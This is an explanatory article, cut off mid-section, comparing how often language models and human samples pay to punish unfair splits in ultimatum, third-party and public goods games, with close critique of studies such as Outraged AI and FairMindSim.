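# Do AI Models Punish Unfairness Less Than Humans Do?

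## What counts as punishing too little?

Norm enforcement means penalizing someone for breaking a shared rule, as when a club expels a cheat or a villager stops speaking to a thief. The enforcer often loses something too, such as time or a friendship, or risks a fight. Economists call it costly punishment when a person gives up some of their own payoff to reduce a rule breaker's payoff. Since the early 1980s, they have measured it with simple games that people play for money, and in most of these games the rule is about fairness.

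Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same games. An experimenter describes the rules in text, and the model writes back a choice. The experimenter then calculates the model's punishment rate, the share of decisions in which it chose to punish, and compares it with the rate for a group of people. The comparison is relevant to any use of a model to moderate posts, judge disputes or report wrongdoing, since these are all forms of norm enforcement.

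In the results so far, some models released in 2025 punished far less often than people, and others far more often. Part of the difficulty is that there is no single human rate to compare them with. How often people punish depends a good deal on who is playing, the stakes and the rules.

### The four games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of $10 out of $100 therefore gives up $10 to take $90 away from the proposer.

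Rejection is one form of second-party punishment, meaning costly punishment by the person who was treated unfairly. Some experiments give that person a separate way to punish. One player divides 100 points however they like, and the other must accept the result. The recipient also has an allowance, and each point they spend from it removes three points from the divider. A recipient who got only 10 of the 100 points might spend 10 from the allowance to remove 30 from the divider. Unlike rejection, this leaves the original split in place and lets the recipient choose how severely to punish.

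Third-party punishment is costly punishment by an onlooker who was not harmed by the breach. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) explain their version with a stake of $100. The first player gives $10 to the second and keeps $90, while the onlooker has $50. If the onlooker pays $10 to punish, the first player loses $30. The first player then has $60 and the onlooker has $40, while the second player still has $10 and gains nothing from the punishment.

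The public goods game involves a group. Members choose how much to pay into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally, so free riders gain at the others' expense. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens and paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot. Player *i*, who pays in *g*ᵢ, earns

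20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 on balance but raises the group's total by 0.6, because each of the four players gets 0.4 from it. If everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens, each earns 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the rest contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. In a second stage, members can buy punishment points against one another. Each point removes a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the price rises from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. A contributor who buys three points against the free rider pays 4 tokens and is left with 20, while the free rider's earnings fall from 44 to 30.8.

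A player who cared only about money would never punish in any of these games if they were played once and anonymously. By the time players can punish, the unfair act is over, and punishing only leaves them poorer. A selfish responder accepts ten dollars because rejecting the offer would leave them with nothing, and a selfish onlooker keeps fifty dollars rather than spend ten of it on punishment. Other selfish players who foresee this have no reason to behave well, so the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the group pays nothing into the pot.

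The argument doesn't hold when people play repeatedly, because a reputation for toughness can earn them money. *The nature of human altruism*, a 2003 review by Fehr and Fischbacher, reports a test in which people played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each time with a new partner. When proposers could look up a responder's past rejections, the smallest offer that responders would accept rose from about 3 units to more than 4 on average, and 82% of responders raised theirs. A one-shot anonymous game removes this selfish reason to punish, so anyone who still punishes there is giving up money for some reason other than future income.

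### How much people punish

Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the founding experiment, for sums of at most ten German marks. The figures here come from Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and 7 of the 21 offered half. A week later, when the players had experience of the game, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. That overall punishment rate of 24% is a poor measure of willingness to punish, because responders who receive decent offers have little to punish. A better measure is how often people reject an offer of a given size. Fehr and Fischbacher report a robust finding across later experiments that responders are very likely to reject anything below a quarter of the sum.

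Henrich and colleagues avoided the problem by using the strategy method, in which each responder says beforehand which of the possible offers they would accept and is held to the answer. The experiments covered 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, with a stake worth one day's local wage. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%. In five societies, among them the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon and the Samburu herders of Kenya, fewer than 15% did. In four populations, more than 60% did. Results varied similarly in the third-party game, where two thirds of onlookers overall paid a fifth of their allowance to punish a player who had given nothing. That share ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane and the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, to over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, punishment became more frequent as the offer shrank towards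 zero.

Personal circumstances explain little of that spread. The responder's population alone accounted for 34.4% of the variation in the smallest offer people would accept. Adding sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised this to 41.5%.

Fehr and Fischbacher introduced the third-party game in Zurich, where student onlookers could spend any part of a 50-point allowance to punish a divider, who lost three points for each one spent. They reported that 55% of onlookers punished dividers who passed on less than half. Onlookers spent an average of 14 points against a divider who gave nothing, counting those who spent none. Holding points back was still slightly profitable, because dividers lost only about 8.4 points to punishment for every 10 they kept back. In a companion experiment that gave victims and onlookers the same tool, victims spent about 4.5 points for every 10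 held back, while onlookers spent 2.1. Only the victims' punishment was heavy enough to make an unfair split unprofitable.

The classic figures for groups measure the effects of punishment more than how often people punished. Fehr and Gächter tested 112 Zurich students. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, members contributed an average of 11.5 of their 20 tokens if they could punish and 3.7 if they could not. When groups stayed together, the averages were 17.0 and 7.5, and by the last round with punishment 82.5% of players contributed all their tokens. Two years later, the same economists reported that cooperation also flourished under punishment when no two players met more than once, and they attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards free riders.

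People don't punish only out of emotion. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, describes four experiments with 74 Mentawai adults, members of a farming people in Indonesia without central political authority, and 600 adults in the United States. Participants wanted the offender to repay the victim's loss in kind. They also wanted a harsher penalty when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had not gained more. Beyond restitution, they endorsed an extra penalty, which was larger for repeat offenders and deliberate acts. The proposed explanation is that punishment serves to repair a relationship by compensating the victim and making a repeat offense unattractive. If that is right, people can get only part of what they want from punishment in the money games. In the third-party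 game, the $30 goes to no one, so someone who declines to pay for the punishment may still care a great deal about the victim.

### Less than whom?

The human baseline is the punishment rate of the human sample that researchers compare a model with. Under-punishment is a punishment rate below that baseline in the same game, and over-punishment is a rate above it. The gap is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. The terms "under-punishment" and "over-punishment" do not imply that the human rate is the right one.

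A model that rejected 10% offers in 30% of its ultimatum games would under-punish by 26.5 points compared with the pooled sample of Henrich and colleagues, but over-punish by more than 15 points compared with the Tsimane or the Samburu. No sample is a neutral standard. Molho (2024), reviewing work across cultures, describes regularities in how people enforce norms, but also substantial variation in how common punishment is and what form it takes, from a victim's revenge to sanctions by an institution. Students supplied most of the early data, but they are an odd standard for another reason as well. Henrich and colleagues point out that behaviour in these games keeps changing through the university years and settles only in the mid-twenties, which is why they excluded their own student sample from comparisons between societies.

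Small samples add noise. Only 22 students played the onlooker in the Zurich third-party game. If the true rate is around 55 or 60%, a sample that small can easily be off by 20 points in either direction. An experimenter can run a model ten thousand times and estimate its rate to within a fraction of a point, but the human rate remains just as uncertain.

A person who rejects $10 gives up real money, whereas a model that gives up ten points only produces text. Comparing a model with people who played for cash therefore mixes the difference between the players with the difference between the stakes. Comparing it with people who answered a hypothetical question is cleaner, but the baseline then measures what people say they would do. The size of a real stake seems to matter less than expected, since Fehr and Fischbacher note that people reject unfair offers even when the sums are large. The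 difference between a game and ordinary life can matter much more. Singh and Garfield, in *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, examined 444 actual transgressions among the Mentawai and found no case of direct punishment by a third party. Victims and their side demanded payment, and nearly a fifth of offences led to no payment at all. These cases would give a baseline of zero for direct punishment by uninvolved Mentawai, even though the Mentawai in the 2026 experiments readily endorsed penalties for wrongdoers.

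Then there is the price of punishing. Cost sensitivity is how much the punishment rate falls as punishing becomes more expensive, and the games set prices in quite different ways:

- In the third-party game of Henrich and colleagues the price is constant. Ten dollars removes thirty, whatever the first player did.
- In the ultimatum game it moves with the offer. Rejecting $10 out of $100 destroys $90 of the proposer's money, nine dollars for each dollar given up. Rejecting $40 destroys $60, a dollar and a half for each. The meanest offers are also the cheapest to punish, so a rejection rate that climbs as offers fall could reflect a sense of fairness, an eye for a bargain, or both.
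- In the public goods game of Fehr and Gächter it rises with the dose. Against a free rider who earned 44 tokens, the first point costs 1 token and removes 4.4. The tenth costs 5 and removes the same 4.4.

A model and a human sample are not comparable if punishing cost them different amounts, even if both experiments are called "third-party punishment". Fehr and Fischbacher report that people give less to others as giving gets more expensive, and the same is probably true of punishing.

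Finally, the experiments offered onlookers different choices. Henrich's onlookers could punish by a fixed amount or not at all, while the Zurich onlookers could choose any amount up to 50 points, and a single point counted as punishing. In another Zurich experiment, two players each decided whether to keep their points or pass them to the other, which tripled them. Some players kept theirs while their partner passed. Of those who could punish their own partner for keeping the points, 66.7% did so, compared with 58.7% of onlookers who could punish someone who had exploited a cooperative partner. These rates are similar, but the victims spent nearly three times as much on punishment, averaging 8.4 points against the onlookers' 3.1. A model that always deducted one point would have a punishment rate of 100% in this game, higher than any human group, yet it would be among the mildest punishers.

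### How often, whom, and in response to what

Even a careful comparison of punishment rates shows only how often players punish. It doesn't show whether they punish the right people, or whether their punishment responds to the severity of the offence and the cost of punishing. If half the splits in a game are stingy, a player who punishes every stingy split and no fair one has a punishment rate of 50%. A player who flips a coin before every decision has the same rate on average. Both match people who punish half the time, but the coin flipper would be a poor choice to enforce a rule because it punishes fair splits as often as stingy ones.

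Most of the people in these experiments were fairly good at targeting, or choosing whom to punish. In the groups that Fehr and Gächter kept together, a member who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, while members who contributed more than the average received little punishment, with no systematic pattern. Zurich onlookers also took into account what a player's partner had done. When a player kept their points, 45.8% of onlookers punished if the partner had passed theirs, compared with 20.8% if the partner had kept theirs too. But human targeting also goes wrong. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations that Henrich and colleagues visited, some responders rejected offers of more than half, and did so more often as the offers grew. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, found groups that punished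 high contributors as much as low ones, a habit known as antisocial punishment.

An experimenter who records only whether people punish can miss how strongly they respond to unfairness. The student onlookers in Zurich cared a lot about how unfair the split was, spending another 2.8 points on punishment for every further 10 points the divider held back. But about 60% of them punished at each level of unfair transfer, whether the divider had passed on 40 points or none, so a chart of punishment rates would be nearly flat. Average rates can also make a model look more like humans than it is. A model that rejects every offer below some threshold and accepts the rest could have the same average rejection rate as a human sample whose rejections taper off gradually as offers improve, even though the humans reject more of the slightly unfair offers and fewer of the very unfair ones.

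Human baselines describe how much people punished in particular experiments for particular stakes, so they don't settle how much anyone ought to punish. The best reason to regard a low rate as a fault comes from the public goods experiments, where contributions collapsed without punishment and held steady or grew with it. But there is also reason to be wary of a high rate, because punishment reduces total earnings before it increases them. In Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups, members earned more with punishment than without it only in the last two of ten rounds.

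Punishment can also enforce bad rules. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the public goods game with the multiplier set so low that paying into the pot did the group no good. Of the 116 people who could punish, 72% did so at least once, and they mostly punished those who paid in little. In one pair of treatments, the threat of punishment raised contributions to an average of 3.4 units per round, compared with 0.7 without it. Judged by their punishment rates, these people would look like diligent enforcers of a norm, but the group would have been better served by a player who never punished.

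## Do models punish unfairness they only witness?

The third-party game is the most direct test of whether a player will enforce a rule at their own expense, because the onlooker has no stake in the split. Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from one version of this game, used in 2025 and 2026 by three teams that all included Zhen Wu, a psychologist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Together they tested about fifteen models. Several punished almost every unequal split, and a few punished far less often than people did.

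### Sixty rounds as an onlooker

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, describe the rules most fully. Two players earn 30 points together and the first divides them, using one of six splits from an even 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. The onlooker, who has a separate 10 points, sees the split and the cost of punishing, which varies from 0 to 9 points, and then accepts or punishes. If they accept, everyone keeps what they have. If they punish, they pay the cost and the divider loses everything, while the recipient's share stays the same. The 60 rounds cover every combination of split and cost once, in random order. The divider and recipient are simulated, and the onlooker meets a new pair each round, so the onlooker cannot build a reputation.

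Suppose the divider keeps 18 points and gives the recipient 12, and punishing the divider costs an onlooker 6. An onlooker who punishes ends up with 4 points, the recipient with 12 and the divider with none. Each point the onlooker spends removes three from the divider, the same rate as in the game that Henrich and colleagues ran around the world. The rate rises to nine if punishing costs 2 points and falls to two if it costs 9.

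The splits in this game are only mildly unfair. Even the worst-treated recipient gets a third of the points, whereas onlookers in the older experiments often saw dividers who had given nothing. Punishing also takes all of the divider's points, so it can create a bigger gap than the one it punishes. After a 16:14 split, it turns a 2-point gap into a 14-point gap. Even at 20:10, the most unfair split, it only reverses the 10-point gap. An onlooker who dislikes inequality therefore has a decent reason not to punish most of these splits, even in the rounds where punishing is free.

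The stakes were also tiny. People received 0.01 yuan per point, so someone who never punished earned 6 yuan (less than one US dollar) over all 60 rounds.

### Four models that punished almost any inequality

In June and July 2025, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of these, o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The human sample was 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with an average age just under 24. Each model played as 1,017 separate agents, and each agent's prompt contained a persona made up of one participant's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires, including one on sensitivity to injustice.

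All four models punished more often than the people did. Allowing for the split and the cost, o3-mini's odds of punishing were 11.7 times the human odds, GPT-3.5's were 34.8 times and R1's were 44.9 times. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these ratios are larger than the ratios between the percentages. If a person had a one in three chance of punishing, o3-mini's chance would be about 85% and R1's about 96%.

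People punished more as the split got worse, but the models' punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and nearly level through 20:10. The models punished a split that left the recipient one point short of an equal share almost as often as one that left the recipient five points short.

The models were also generally less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. Adding about 3 points to the cost cut people's odds of punishing by more than half. To measure the difference, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each group's choices from the unfairness of the split, the cost, and two emotion ratings the players had given. They then calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Cost accounted for 31% of the total in people and between 11% and 28% in the models.

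A second measure also shows the direction of the effect, with a more negative score meaning that a high cost discouraged punishment more. People scored −0.286, o3-mini −0.229, R1 −0.182 and V3 −0.091. GPT-3.5 scored +0.142 because it tended to punish *more* as punishing became more expensive, which is hard to explain except as a failure to follow the game. The two reasoning models came closest to people when the researchers combined the weights on cost and emotion, although both still punished far more than people did.

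The points in the game were worth very little to the human participants. The most expensive punishment cost 0.09 yuan, around one US cent, yet people still held back when the cost went up. They seem to have treated the points as worth keeping because the game presented them that way, and the models had the same description of the game. This weakens the possibility, raised by Liu and colleagues, that a language model has no reason to save points because they mean nothing to it.

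The paper also suggests that the models may have learned "punish unfairness" as the correct answer to this kind of problem and apply it with little regard to the details. This explanation fits the data better, because it would produce the jump at 16:14 and the flat line after it. It would also explain why the models' choices were so regular. In rounds it hadn't seen, the classifier predicted 88% to 99% of the models' choices, compared with 77% of human choices.

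### The effect of asking about feelings

Players in this experiment did more than accept or punish. After seeing each split, and again after deciding, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how intensely they felt it, on scales from −100 to 100. Among the unfair rounds, more negative ratings went with more punishment. With cost held constant, the correlation was −0.19 in people, −0.44 in V3, −0.62 in R1 and −0.73 in o3-mini. (GPT-3.5 again stood apart, at −0.10.)

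This correlation doesn't establish that the emotion rating influenced the choice, so Liu and colleagues ran a second study without the emotion questions, leaving the 60 rounds otherwise unchanged for the models. Asking for the ratings raised punishment. According to the fitted coefficients, the questions roughly doubled the odds of punishing in people and o3-mini, multiplied them more than fivefold in R1 and more than tenfold in V3, and had an even larger effect on GPT-3.5. When asked for ratings, players also punished slightly unfair splits more readily and paid less attention to cost.

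The human half of this comparison was small. Seventy-six people played 5 rounds without emotion questions, 10 rounds with them and then 5 more without. Their punishment rate rose modestly when the questions appeared and stayed above its starting level after they disappeared. Another 66 people solved simple sums on the same kind of grid instead of rating their emotions, and their punishment rate didn't change. So in people, the rise probably came from the content of the questions rather than the interruption. The direct comparison between the two groups is less precise than it looks because the statistical test treated 1,420 decisions by 142 people as if they were independent.

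Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have emotion-like states that guide their decisions. A simpler explanation is that asking about feelings implies the split is something to be upset about, and a model that has just written a rating of −80 tends to make a choice consistent with it. The reported results with sums come from people, so they don't show which explanation is right for models.

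For the comparison with people, the existence of the effect matters more than which reading is right. People and models in the first study all answered the emotion questions, but the questions pushed V3, R1 and GPT-3.5 towards punishment much more than they pushed people. Part of the over-punishment measured in those three models therefore comes from the questionnaire. The questionnaire can't explain o3-mini's over-punishment, because the questions affected it about as much as they affected people, and its odds of punishing were still almost twelve times theirs.

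### FairMindSim: from 13% to 83%

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and got much more varied results. Their paper, *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, published at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, turned the game into a benchmark called FairMindSim. They ran ten models released between February and late 2025. Their human sample matches that of *Outraged AI* in size (1,017), average age (23.65) and questionnaire scores, so it is almost certainly the same group of people. The two studies should therefore not count as independent measurements of how much humans punish.

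The results below include each model's score on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that Lei and colleagues used to measure general capability.

| Player | Exam score | Punishment rate | Difference from people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 35.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 13.2% | −21.9 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 32.9% | −2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.3% | 20.0% | −15.1 |
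| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | 48.9% | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.8% | 71.4% | +36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15.4% | 57.9% | +22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 79.3% | +44.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 11.8% | 82.7% | +47.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 36.3% | +1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 44.4% | +9.4 |

Seven of the ten models punished more than people and three punished less. The differences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are too small to mean much, because with 1,017 people the standard error of the human rate can be as high as 1.6 points. The other eight models were well above or below the human rate. A researcher's conclusion would therefore have depended on the models tested, with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone suggesting that language models punish less than humans, and DeepSeek and Qwen models alone suggesting that they punish more.

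The paper defines the punishment rate in two conflicting ways. Its formula covers only the rounds with an unfair split, but its description of the table says the rates are averages over all 60 rounds. The second definition appears to be correct. Lei and colleagues also tested how well a purely selfish player, who accepts whenever punishing costs money, would predict each set of choices. It correctly predicted 65% of people's choices and 17% of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's. Those figures equal 100% minus the punishment rates in the table, and they would be higher if the table left out the fair rounds.

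If the rounds had the same mix as in *Outraged AI*, 10 of the 60 splits were equal, and a player who punished every unequal split and no equal one would have a punishment rate of 83.3%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's rate was 82.7%, so it must have punished nearly every unequal split, including those where the recipient was one point short of half and punishing cost nearly everything the onlooker had. By the same arithmetic, R1 punished about 95% of the unequal splits, which fits well with its odds ratio in the earlier study. People punished at most 42% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro at most 16%.

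The lowest punishment rates are harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 as restrained, and attribute this to stronger reasoning that takes context into account. But a player who liked keeping points would also punish rarely. Gemini 3 Pro punished in about 8 of its 60 rounds. It was responding in proportion to the unfairness if those rounds had the most unfair splits, but mostly protecting its own score if they were the ones where punishing meant giving up few or no points. The selfish player described above predicts 88% of Gemini 3 Pro's choices correctly. Adding a dislike of unfairness raises this to 92% and fits the data better overall, so Gemini 3 Pro wasn't indifferent to the split. Published punishment rates for each split and each number of points given up would show how much of its leniency came from wanting to keep points.

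GPT-5's punishment rate was within about 2 points of people's, but its emotion ratings were the least varied of all ten models, with a diversity score of 0.20 compared with 1.08 for people.

### Does strictness change over the game?

Sixty rounds are enough for a player to become stricter or more lenient as they go, and Lei and colleagues built a mathematical model to capture this. They call it the Belief-Reward Alignment Behavior Evolution Model. Each player has a belief, *bel*, which is a number for how strongly they hold to the fairness norm. In round *j*, the pull towards punishing is

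Φ*ⱼ* = β₁ × *bel*ⱼ₋₁ × *E*ⱼ + β₂ × *R*ⱼ₋₁ − *C*

where *E* is the unfairness of the split, *R* is the reward the player has accumulated so far and *C* is a fixed threshold. The two β terms are weights on belief and money. A standard S-shaped function converts Φ into *P*, the probability of punishing, so that a Φ of zero means a 50% chance. After the choice, the belief changes:

*bel*ⱼ = *bel*ⱼ₋₁ + η × (*y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ)

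Here *y* is 1 if the player punished and 0 if they accepted, and η is the learning rate. If a player with a 30% chance of punishing does punish, their belief rises by 0.7 × η and they become a little stricter. If they accept, it falls by 0.3 × η. The idea comes from cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have just done. The formula as printed leaves out the cost of punishing in the current round, even though that is one of the two things the game varies.

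The researchers compared the belief model with simpler models, including one that assumes each player has a fixed dislike of unfairness. They scored each model with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits and penalizes every extra parameter. Lower scores are better. For people, the fixed-dislike model did slightly better, scoring 41.9 against 43.4 for the belief model. It also fit better for five of the ten language models, including the three with the highest exam scores, while the belief model fit better for the other five.

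A further test also found little sign that most players grew stricter or more lenient during the game. When Lei and colleagues switched off the belief updates and changed nothing else, the AIC improved for people and for seven of the ten models. The updates clearly helped only with GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models. The paper's own results give little support to its claim that advanced models are better at adapting their beliefs over time. But they make the punishment rates easier to use, because a single average describes a player well if the player doesn't change.

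### Do more capable models show more restraint?

FairMindSim's main claim is that punishment rates change with model capability in two phases. Lei and colleagues read the table as showing that models of middling ability, such as R1 and the Qwen3 models, are rigid and punish too much, and that beyond a certain level of ability, punishment falls and models converge on human-like leniency. They cite a rank correlation of −0.56 between exam score and punishment rate, which they call significant, and a curve that rises and then falls, which accounts for 51% of the variation in the rates.

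Ten models are too few for either figure to support that conclusion. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 in size to pass the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce one as strong as −0.56 about 9% of the time. A curve whose bend can be chosen freely would fit ten points equally well by chance about 8% of the time. Both calculations understate the role of chance because they treat ten models from five developers as unrelated cases.

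The correlation also depends on a score that looks like a copying mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's text-only exam score is 0.2632, identical to GPT-5's, but on the full exam, which includes questions with images, Claude scored 0.1372 and GPT-5 scored 0.2532. If Claude's text-only score were close to its full score, the rank correlation would weaken from −0.56 to about −0.28, which is a very weak relationship for ten models.

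Even if the trend is real, it doesn't bring models closer to human behaviour. The model closest to the human rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the second-lowest exam score. The two weakest models differed from the human rate by an average of 5 points, and the three strongest by an average of 13. Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model, is further below the human rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro is above it.

Comparing older and newer models from the same developer gives a better argument for a decline than the one in the paper, because it removes some of the differences unrelated to capability. The table includes such a pair for three developers, and the newer model punished less in each. Google's rate fell from 48.9% to 13.2%, Anthropic's from 36.3% to 20.0% and OpenAI's from 44.4% to 32.9%. This is suggestive, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all three rates would fall by chance one time in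 eight. Only OpenAI's newer model was closer to the human rate than its predecessor. The other two developers' rates started near or above the human rate and fell well below it.

The comparison across developers is much less useful, because four of the five models in the middle of the exam ranking come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, and those four punish most heavily. We can't use the table to separate the effect of middling ability from that of how the two companies train their models.

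Evidence from other games suggests that the developer may matter more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or model generation did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's smaller models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. These opposite trends suggest that greater capability doesn't push social behaviour in a single direction. However, the study measured cooperation rather than punishment, and a model could be both generous and lenient.

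### Playing a person, and playing a judge

Both large studies had the models imitate people. FairMindSim's prompt includes the line "Forget you are an AI model" and requires the agent's decisions to reflect conscientiousness and prosocial values. It then supplies a persona, such as a 22-year-old man from Guangdong province, with scores for depression, autistic traits, emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice, each listed next to the sample average.

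So Gemini 3 Pro's punishment rate of 13.2% measures how often it punished while role-playing a series of mostly young Chinese adults. This might be the right measure for simulating people in an experiment. It is less clear that it predicts what the model would do as a moderator, where nobody asks it to play a particular person. The human rate is also a limited baseline for people in general, because 82% of the participants were from China and their average age was under 24, when behaviour in these games is still changing.

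The prompts also include judgments about fairness and cost. The published example describes a 19:11 split as unfair and the unfairness of a 17:13 split as moderate. The prompt also describes a cost of $3 as low and a cost of $6 as high. A model only has to connect the word "unfair" with the option to punish, which could help explain why some models punished regardless of the cost. However, every model saw the same labels, and Gemini 3 Pro still accepted most of the splits labeled unfair.

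Leaving out the persona can change the result completely. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it with a partner. They could then pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. Without personas, every agent punished, even at a setting that makes the model's answers more random. The agents differed from one another as people do only after the researchers added personas. Agents punished significantly less when the prompt told them that their decision would stay private, although they still punished a good deal. In the public version, the agents knew that someone would later decide whether to trust them with money, so they could earn back the $2 by punishing.

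Randomness in the models' answers has little effect on how often they punish. Lei and colleagues repeated the game for six of their models with the randomness turned down to its minimum, and no punishment rate moved by as much as one percentage point. R1's rate went from 79.3% to 79.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 13.2% to 13.1%. Changing the wording of the prompt is a more informative test, and it made a large difference for the emotion questions in *Outraged AI*.

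It is also unclear which DeepSeek model produced the 71.4% in the table. The main text of the FairMindSim paper lists DeepSeek-V3.2 among its ten models, but the appendix gives an identifier for a version of V3 from March 2025. If the appendix is right, the 71.4% belongs to the version Liu and colleagues tested, and the exam score beside it belongs to a later model. That would be another reason to distrust the correlation with capability.

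### A smaller study with a different GPT-3.5

The third study, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave the game to smaller and older models. It compared 54 people recruited online with five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model played as 104 agents with personas drawn from Chinese population statistics. The rules were nearly the same as in the larger studies, with 60 rounds, a $30 split and $10 for the onlooker, whom the prompt calls "the judge".

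DeepSeek-V3 punished the most and largely ignored the cost. Llama-3-8B also punished often, but its choices depended only loosely on how unfair the split was. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished, while the much larger Qwen3-235B-Instruct punished almost every time. The two GPT models had average rates close to the human one, but they accepted fair splits and punished the most unfair ones more often than people did. People varied more in their choices, and they punished less as the split became fairer or the cost rose.

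The result for V3 agrees with the other two studies, but the result for GPT-3.5 doesn't. In *Outraged AI*, GPT-3.5 had some of the highest odds of punishing and responded to cost in the wrong direction, while here it looks almost human. The difference could come from the prompts, which used different personas and wording. The prompt from Zhou and colleagues states that $15 may indicate a fair distribution and that other amounts are "not absolutely fair". The two teams may also have used different versions of the model. The rules of the game can't explain the difference, and neither can the presence of emotion questions, because both prompts asked for emotion ratings. Because the results conflict, a single experiment is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 is a heavy punisher or a human-like one.

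A later version of the work, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), increased the human sample to 104 people with an average age of 32 and set the models' randomness to zero. It reached the same broad conclusion, that the models punished unfair dividers and responded to both the size of the inequality and the cost.

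### Newer models

The newest model tested in any of these onlooker games is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Research on models from 2026 has mostly measured other behavior. Affonso, for example, reports how 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate, bargain and compete.

The closest thing to a more recent onlooker test involves a stranger's judgement rather than an unfair split. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about a judgement made by a stranger, Person X, and could then send Person X up to 30 cents. Person X had relied on statistical likelihood in one condition and treated the possibilities as equally likely in the other. People disapproved of Person X in the first condition and sent a median of 0 cents, compared with 15 cents in the second. Unlike the sanctions above, refusing to send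 money costs the onlooker nothing.

Claude and GPT-4o differed from people in every comparison of the amounts they sent. People used the whole range from 0 to 30 cents, while the two models sent only 0 or 15. Sending either nothing or a fair half is a cruder response than people's, much like the jump from acceptance to punishment at 16:14 in the models that Liu and colleagues tested a year earlier. Claude also rated the statistical Person X at or near the maximum for both immorality and incompetence, while GPT-4o's ratings were similar to people's.

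## Does reasoning make models punish less?

The onlooker games don't clearly show whether reasoning makes models punish less. The reasoning models o3-mini and R1 were more sensitive to the cost of punishing than the other models Liu and colleagues tested, but both punished far more often than people did. Comparing unrelated models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size, training and developer.

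*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing models from the same developer with and without reasoning. It concluded that reasoning makes models less cooperative and less willing to punish, but its results support the claim about cooperation much better than the claim about punishment.

### Five pairs of models, six games

Li and Shirado, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the final version of their paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. They tested five pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. In two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the same model played with its thinking mode off and on. The other three pairs were separate models: GPT-4o and o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each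 of these pairs had similar underlying training because their developer released them close together, but other differences between them could affect the results.

Each model played each game 100 times at default settings. The prompts presented each game as part of a study and included no persona or questions about emotions, so the results are probably closer to a model's ordinary behaviour than those of the persona-based onlooker studies.

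Three of the games measured cooperation. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points with a partner who had no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each chose whether to keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received double. In the public goods game, four players each contributed either all 100 of their points or none.

The other three games measured punishment:

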